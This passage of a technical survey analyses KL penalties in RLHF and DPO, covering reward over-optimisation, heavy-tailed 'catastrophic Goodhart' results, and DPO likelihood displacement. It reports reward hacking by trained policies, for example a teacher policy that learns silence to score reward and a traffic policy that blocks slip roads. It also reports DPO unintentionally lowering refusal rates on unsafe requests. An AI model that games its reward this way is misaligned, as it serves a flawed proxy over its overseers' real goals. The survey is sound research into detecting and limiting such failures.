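| Proxy and method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
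|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, best-of-n, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 4B, exponential weighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The team produced the noisy labels by drawing each choice from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of the labels. Exponential weighting replaces best-of-n with the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, computed over the 8,192 sampled responses.

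The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they are less decisive between $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$. With the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, and $\ln M$ fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly better. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range of data, so separating them clearly would take much larger datasets.

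The good fit is a little surprising because the theory assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores were skewed towards low values for all four prompts the team examined.

The experiment used a gold model in place of people and reweighted or selected responses without training a policy. It supports the claim that useful optimisation grows slowly with data, but it does not make $\ln(pM)$ nats a stopping rule for PPO. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and nobody can measure $p$ directly for a real dataset.

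## What a small KL divergence does and does not guarantee

A developer who keeps a policy within a few nats of the reference knows something definite about it, whatever the flaws of the reward model. Take any event, such as giving dangerous advice. If it has probability $q$ under the reference and $p$ under the policy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

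The right-hand side is the KL divergence that remains if we record only whether the event happened. Ignoring the other details of a response can hide differences between two policies but cannot create any, so the full divergence is at least this large. The table gives the smallest divergence, in nats, at which an event can reach a given probability:

| Probability under the reference | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 100% |
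|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

A small KL divergence therefore prevents a rare event from becoming common. If the divergence is limited to 1 nat, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can reach at most about 9.5%. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares this with total variation distance, which limits the change in an event's probability instead of the ratio. A limit of 0.01 on that distance would allow an event that is impossible under the reference to reach nearly 1%, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence would keep its probability at zero.

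The guarantee is much weaker when a rare event only has to become occasional. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1% takes only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, which is less than most training runs reach. If a model answers a million prompts a day, the number of such responses rises from one a day to 10,000. How much this matters depends on what those responses contain and how the reward model scores them.

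### When a few responses earn enormous scores

Suppose ordinary responses score about zero, and the reward model mistakenly gives a high score to a useless response that the reference produces one time in a million. Raising that response's probability to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, whatever its score. The average proxy reward rises by 0.1 if the response scores 10, and by about 1,000 if it scores 100,000. In both cases 99% of the responses are as good as before, so the true reward barely changes.

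A KL penalty would not keep the probability of the useless response at 1% in the second case. With $\beta=1$, a policy that always gives this response loses 13.8 points to the penalty but gains 100,000 in reward. If the response scored only 10, the same penalty would keep its probability to about 2%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this example into a theorem about *heavy-tailed* rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

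$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{st}\,P(r>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0$$

If the proxy reward has a heavy-tailed distribution under the reference policy, such as a power law rather than a light-tailed normal or exponential distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The proof takes all the responses that score above a threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$. Each scores more than $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. The cost is at most about $-(c/t)\ln P(r>t)$ nats. For a heavy tail, $-\ln P(r>t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost falls to zero as the threshold rises. The next table works this out for $c=10$, with a heavy tail of $P(r>t)=t^{-3}$ and a light tail of $P(r>t)=e^{-t}$:

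| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one. With the heavy tail, the same gain can come with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light tail, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

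The result carries over to language models because a policy that chooses one token at a time can produce any reweighting of complete responses. If the true reward is light-tailed and errors in the reward model make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward whose true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". In the theorem, true reward fails to improve but does not collapse, despite the name. The policy would do real harm only if the rare high-scoring responses were so harmful that even a tiny share of them mattered.

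### When errors are mild and independent

The same paper has a reassuring result for light tails. Write the proxy reward as $r=v+\varepsilon$, where $v$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by

$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{v/\beta}\,e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$$

If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $v$. The policy then has the same average true reward as it would with a perfect reward model, and this average rises whenever $\beta$ falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the average rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

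The reward model's error still adds to the KL divergence without adding true reward. Suppose the true reward $v$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the average true reward and the average error each rise by 2 points, and the divergence is 4 nats. A perfect reward model would give the same gain in true reward at a divergence of 2 nats.

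Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 are scored with an error that has a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. As we select for ever higher scores, almost all the selected responses are mediocre ones with large positive errors. They report that the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 0. By my calculation from their assumptions, it should approach 1, but in either case it stops rising.

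The gold scores in the previous section probably fell because reward error and response quality are somehow dependent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

### How extreme are real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama 2 chat model. They found little sign of heavy tails. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, while Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

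Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points, so exploiting this flaw would be a very inefficient way for the chat model to gain reward.

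The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it could have missed worse flaws. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Their theorem does not predict that training will find the policies it describes, and they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would grow together. Any upper limit on the reward rules out unlimited gains, but imposing one by clipping distorts the reward where extreme values are real, as with a trading agent's profits.

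Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores and used a stronger reward model as the gold judge. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed.

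They compared KL with *Rényi divergences*, which give more weight to large probability ratios. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm:

$$D_2(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% multiplies its probability by 10,000. The ratio of new to old probability then averages about 101 under the new policy, so the order-2 Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats, compared with 0.08 for KL. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off.

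Zhang and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 1 for every penalty. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL, so the same $\beta$ restrains the policy more, and some of the stability may come from the stronger penalty. The experiment shows what happens if rewards become heavy-tailed, but it is not evidence that ordinary reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards.

### A reference that leaves room for what its demonstrators would never do

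Even with a well-behaved reward, a policy close to the reference is only as safe as the reference. Developers usually want the policy to stay close to people they trust, but the KL divergence measures its distance from a model that imitates those people.

KL divergences do not add up the way distances do. Suppose the demonstrators never take some harmful action, and the reference takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. The divergence of the demonstrators from the reference is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the demonstrators, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. Imitation training does little to prevent this, because it reduces the forward KL, which mainly penalises a model for leaving out things the demonstrators do.

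Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must leave some probability on many actions its demonstrators would refuse, because it cannot predict with certainty what they would do in an unfamiliar situation. An optimiser can then find those actions and make them frequent.

They prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour, each written as a program, and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that fits the data, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then pursues the highest reward. The event has never happened, so the data fit both programs equally well. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Switching to the reward-seeking behaviour therefore adds at most about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats to the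 KL divergence, or 14 nats for 20 extra bits.

More demonstrations help very little here. They make today's events familiar, but other simple events will still never have occurred, and the complexity of the simplest one rises extraordinarily slowly as the data grows. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real language model is such an imitator, so the theorem is a reason for concern but does not measure the risk in practice. It also assumes that behaviour with nearly the highest reward has a short description. This is plausible when the reward is easy to state and the optimiser can find the behaviour by searching.

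### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight pretrained model. A policy played a teacher, and Mixtral both wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, the teacher earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

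The team had trouble with an ordinary per-token KL penalty. Either the policy found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never improved. So they built the policy so that its KL divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points, and empty turns are so short that many of them fit into 256 tokens. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

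| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10-nat policy | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat policy | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain if the reference shows it in at least one in $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral itself.

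That estimate is a judgement, since nobody counted such conversations. The reference was also a raw pretrained model. An SFT model trained on good conversations might assign silence much less probability, so the same KL limit would allow less of it. The experiment still shows that an optimiser can find a simple, unhelpful pattern in a reference and make it dominant with only a modest KL divergence from that reference.

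### Total KL and KL per token

The teacher used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. An empty turn is unlikely at the start of a conversation, but after several of them the reference gives another one a high probability. Suppose the reference gives an empty turn a probability of 0.05 in each of the first three turns and 0.99 after that. Three empty turns use $3\ln 20$, or 9.0 nats, and the next fifty use only 0.5 nats in total.

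Averaging the KL divergence over tokens hides this kind of switch. A switch that adds 10 nats in total adds 0.04 nats per token to the average over 256 tokens, and 0.0001 over 100,000. A fixed limit on the average would therefore allow more such switches as the text gets longer.

Cohen and colleagues checked this by lengthening the conversations without increasing the total KL budget, which lowered the KL per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although a lower KL per token might be expected to make the conversations look more like the reference. The researchers advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

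### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues also propose a different kind of reference, which is *pessimistic*. It keeps every explanation of the demonstrators that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations gives it. For example, suppose two explanations remain:

| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Pessimistic reference |
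|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column sums to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the pessimistic imitator asks a person for help. If one of the plausible explanations correctly describes the demonstrators, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrators, which is not guaranteed with an ordinary imitator.

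This approach requires a person to be available, although the theory shows that requests for help become rarer over time. Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the ensemble could miss the same explanation. Staying close to human behaviour might also prevent a system from doing much better than people.

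### Small harmful changes and large harmless ones

KL measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed, regardless of what the responses contain. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially.

Suppose the reference policy opens one response in twenty with a greeting, and a new policy always does. This change adds $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, to the KL divergence on every prompt. Another policy matches the reference except on one prompt in a thousand, where it always gives a harmful answer and the divergence is 10 nats. Its average divergence over all prompts is 0.01 nats, about 300 times smaller than that of the policy that only adds greetings.

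Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask which measure of distance would support a guarantee about the true reward. They start by noting that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in familiar conditions. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed used its cars to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockade never reached their destinations.

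Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-1$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the average probability ratio minus one, so it contains the same information as the order-2 Rényi divergence. If the proxy and true rewards have correlation $r$ and are both measured in standard deviations, the proxy's error can have contributed at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy's gain. Subtracting this from the gain and dividing by $r$ gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations if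 $\chi^2$ is 1, but may fall by up to 0.25 if $\chi^2$ is 4.

Chi-squared is also large in the earlier example of an extreme score. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% gives a $\chi^2$ of about 100, so an average reward could move by up to 10 standard deviations, measured under the reference. If that response scores 100,000 and the others score zero, the standard deviation is 100 and the average rises by 1,000, or about 10 standard deviations. The KL divergence of 0.08 nats does not indicate that a change this large is possible.

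However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the KL divergence grows. At 10 nats, $\chi^2$ is at least $e^{10}-1$, or about 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 65 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a policy could improve both rewards but the bound is never positive. Preference optimisation with a chi-squared penalty builds on a related theory.

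### Actions and the situations they lead to

A KL penalty usually compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues would also change this, and instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, which they call its *occupancy measure*.

A clear example is a simulated insulin pump. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step. Each dose stays close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

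The team trained policies in five environments. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Environment | No penalty | Reference | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
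| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

In the blood glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from comparing occupancy, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. In the tomato-watering task, most of the improvement came from using chi-squared instead of KL. In the chat task, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between KL runs, so the result is weak evidence for replacing the usual KL penalty.

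Penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent in the chat task because the model writes one response and the episode ends. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where an early action changes what the model sees later. Part of this difference has the same cause as the problem with KL per token, since Laidlaw and colleagues' action penalty averages over steps and can stay small while the total grows. The total KL over an episode is at least as large as the divergence between the situations the two policies reach, so a tight limit on the total would have restrained the glucose levels too.

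### A limit on damage

Even Kwa and colleagues describe the KL penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward, so its defenders can reply that it was never a proof of safety. It did this well in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. Without a penalty, the policy's true reward ended up far below the reference policy's in all five environments. With a KL penalty on actions, it was above the reference in four and slightly below it in the fifth. However, the researchers chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot do.

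There is also a simple reason to expect a strong penalty to help. When $\beta$ is very large, the gain in true reward is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{proxy reward},\,\text{true reward})$$

If the two rewards are positively correlated under the reference, a small first step away from it improves the policy. In the earlier four-response example, the covariance is 0.425. At $\beta=4$ the formula predicts a gain of 0.11, and the exact gain is 0.10, even though the reward model badly overrates one answer. The approximation holds only while $\beta$ is large compared with the scores, so a single score of 100,000 would require a very large $\beta$.

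*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about far more capable systems. It gives conditions under which fully optimising almost any imperfect objective ends in catastrophe. It also proves "Goldilocks' Law", which states that, however little information the designer provides about the true reward, some proxy and some strength of KL constraint do better than the starting policies.

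The theorem gives no method for finding the right strength. It also assumes that the starting policies are harmless because they know nothing about the world and are too incompetent to cause a disaster. A language model trained on human text does know things about the world, so Cohen and colleagues' concern about the reference still applies.

Marklund and colleagues add that keeping a system near a base policy limits the good it can do as well as the harm, and that early stopping has the same drawback. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same objection and instead adds a correction to the reward for the reward model's uncertainty. Its training objective has no explicit KL penalty. The method uses KL divergence only to track how far the policy has drifted and to set the size of the correction.

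## Direct preference optimisation and its implicit anchor

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty samples responses throughout training and uses them to estimate how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does neither, but its loss is derived from the KL-penalised objective and contains both $\beta$ and the reference policy, so it has an implicit anchor. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment, so many models have relied on that anchor.

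### Solving for the reward

The best policy under a KL penalty is $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises

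$$-\ln\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is the usual reward-model loss, with $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the *implicit reward*. They prove that the substitution excludes no preferences that Bradley-Terry can describe. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and DPO in effect picks the constant that makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1.

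### What β and the reference policy still do

Training normally starts from the reference, where both log-ratios are zero and so is the margin $m$. From there, $\beta$ sets how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. In the earlier example where 80% of readers preferred one answer, DPO multiplied its odds by 4 at $\beta=1$. The best margin is $\ln 4$ at any $\beta$, so in general the factor is $4^{1/\beta}$:

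| β | Growth in the odds that fits an 80% preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | about a million times |
| 0.05 | about a trillion times |

The large factors are less extreme than they look, because a factor of a million over a 200-token response averages 0.07 nats per token. As with an explicit penalty, a smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to move further from the reference policy.

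$\beta$ also appears in the gradient. DPO raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, as in SPIN. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin reaches 3 only after the winner's odds over the loser have grown by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion.

Most datasets record only one verdict for each pair, so the DPO loss may have no minimum at a finite margin. If the same response wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO, a close relative of DPO, replaces the loss with $(m-1)^2$, which is lowest when the margin $m$ is exactly 1. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy before it gets there.

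### Policies with the same loss and very different behaviour

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the two responses in each pair, and only through the gap between their log-ratios. Suppose the reference gives the preferred and the rejected response a probability of 0.010 each. It also gives one in a million to X, a useless response that nobody has judged. Three policies, A, B and C, could then have the same loss:

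| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | X | All others | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.980 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.890 | 0.585 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.9945 | 0.585 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.900 | 0.0945 | 0.585 | 12.1 |

Policies A, B and C all increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of ten. Policy A does this by raising the preferred response's probability. Policies B and C halve that probability and divide the rejected response's by twenty, which shifts probability to responses outside the pair. Policy C gives X nine-tenths of the total probability. An explicit penalty with $\beta=0.1$ would subtract 1.2 points from C and almost nothing from B, but the DPO loss is the same for both.

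This does not contradict the derivation, which assumes that the comparisons determine the log-ratio of every response, whereas real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. The simplest example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) has three responses. The first beat the second once and lost to it once, and the third appears in no comparison. If the reference gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them achieves this, and so does one that gives almost all of it to the third.

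The same team tested whether training produces such policies. They built a small tree of choices with three options at each step, fine-tuned a recurrent network on three paths, and then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. With $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, DPO, IPO and a third variant called SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs moved it to different paths, as expected if many policies fit equally well. However, a single comparison is an extreme case, and language models share parameters across responses, which restricts where the probability can go.

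### Preferred responses that lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the move from the reference to B or C *likelihood displacement*. The loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

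They showed that both kinds occur even with one prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, the team trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred answer's probability | Answers that gained included |
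|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes" because of how a network computes logits. Each token has a vector, the network produces another vector for the context, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO pushes the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's.

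Suppose each token vector has two coordinates, the first of which measures how affirmative the word is. Let "Yes" be $(1,1)$, "No" be $(-1,1)$ and "Never" be $(-2,1)$. "No" minus "Never" is $(1,0)$, which points towards affirmation. Moving the context vector one unit that way changes the logits by $+1$ for "Yes", $-1$ for "No" and $-2$ for "Never":

| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
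| 0 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.011 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.864 |

DPO raises the odds of "No" over "Never" from 17 to about 126, as intended, but "Yes" becomes the most likely response. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other cancels what makes them negative.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the similarity score $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's internal context vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score predicts more displacement. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one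 response into the other did not predict displacement.

The most worrying result came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. The team sampled two responses per prompt from each model and, when only one was a refusal, labelled it as preferred. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. DPO still cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, on the training prompts. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

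Displacement is often harmless elsewhere, and some of it is to be expected. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers often run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. For such samples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$$

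which is negative whenever the policy has moved at all. In their experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as the preferred responses lost probability. So a modest fall accompanies improvement, and the fall alone does not reveal where the probability went.

### Adding an SFT term

A common remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$-\ln\sigma(m)-\lambda\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

One set of experiments in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) uses this form with $\beta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The experiments measure the preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference, which leaves the gradient unchanged. In the earlier example, $\lambda=0.1$ makes policy A's loss 0.30 lower than B's, because A gives the preferred response twenty times the probability. The $\lambda$ term is the same for B and C, because both give that response a probability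 of 0.005.

The SFT term did prevent the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, while keeping more brought the displacement back. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals, so they provided little information about whether to refuse.

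### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Using about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

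Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. With a weak anchor, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse while the divergence kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and over-optimised almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower at the same $\beta$, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Similar patterns appeared with Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons.

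Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of the gold score, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted them about as well as the formula did, so the results support the hump shape more than that particular formula.

Longer summaries explain only part of the over-optimisation. A version of DPO that corrects for length still over-optimised with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, perhaps more severely, and performed worse than ordinary DPO at low divergences. Smaller models relied more on length, which explained more of the variation in their implicit rewards.

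The usual training statistics also don't show when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred summary had a clear relation to the win rate. This makes sense if the damage happens on responses outside the data. A policy trained with DPO is its own reward model, so if it overrates a response that nobody judged, it also produces that response too often.

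### Coverage and the limits of a KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that with a fixed dataset even an exact KL penalty is too weak. Their argument depends on *coverage*, which is how well the responses in the comparisons represent those a policy would produce. If the reference wrote the responses, they measure it by

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

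which is one plus the chi-squared divergence from the previous section. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1 in 200 has a coefficient of 200, and one would need about 200 samples to see that response once. A high coefficient means poor coverage.

The coefficient $C(\pi)$ limits how much larger a learned reward's error can be on the policy's responses than on the reference's. If the average squared error on the reference's responses is $\varepsilon^2$, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the average error on the policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. KL divergence gives no comparable limit, since it can stay small while $C(\pi)$ is very large.

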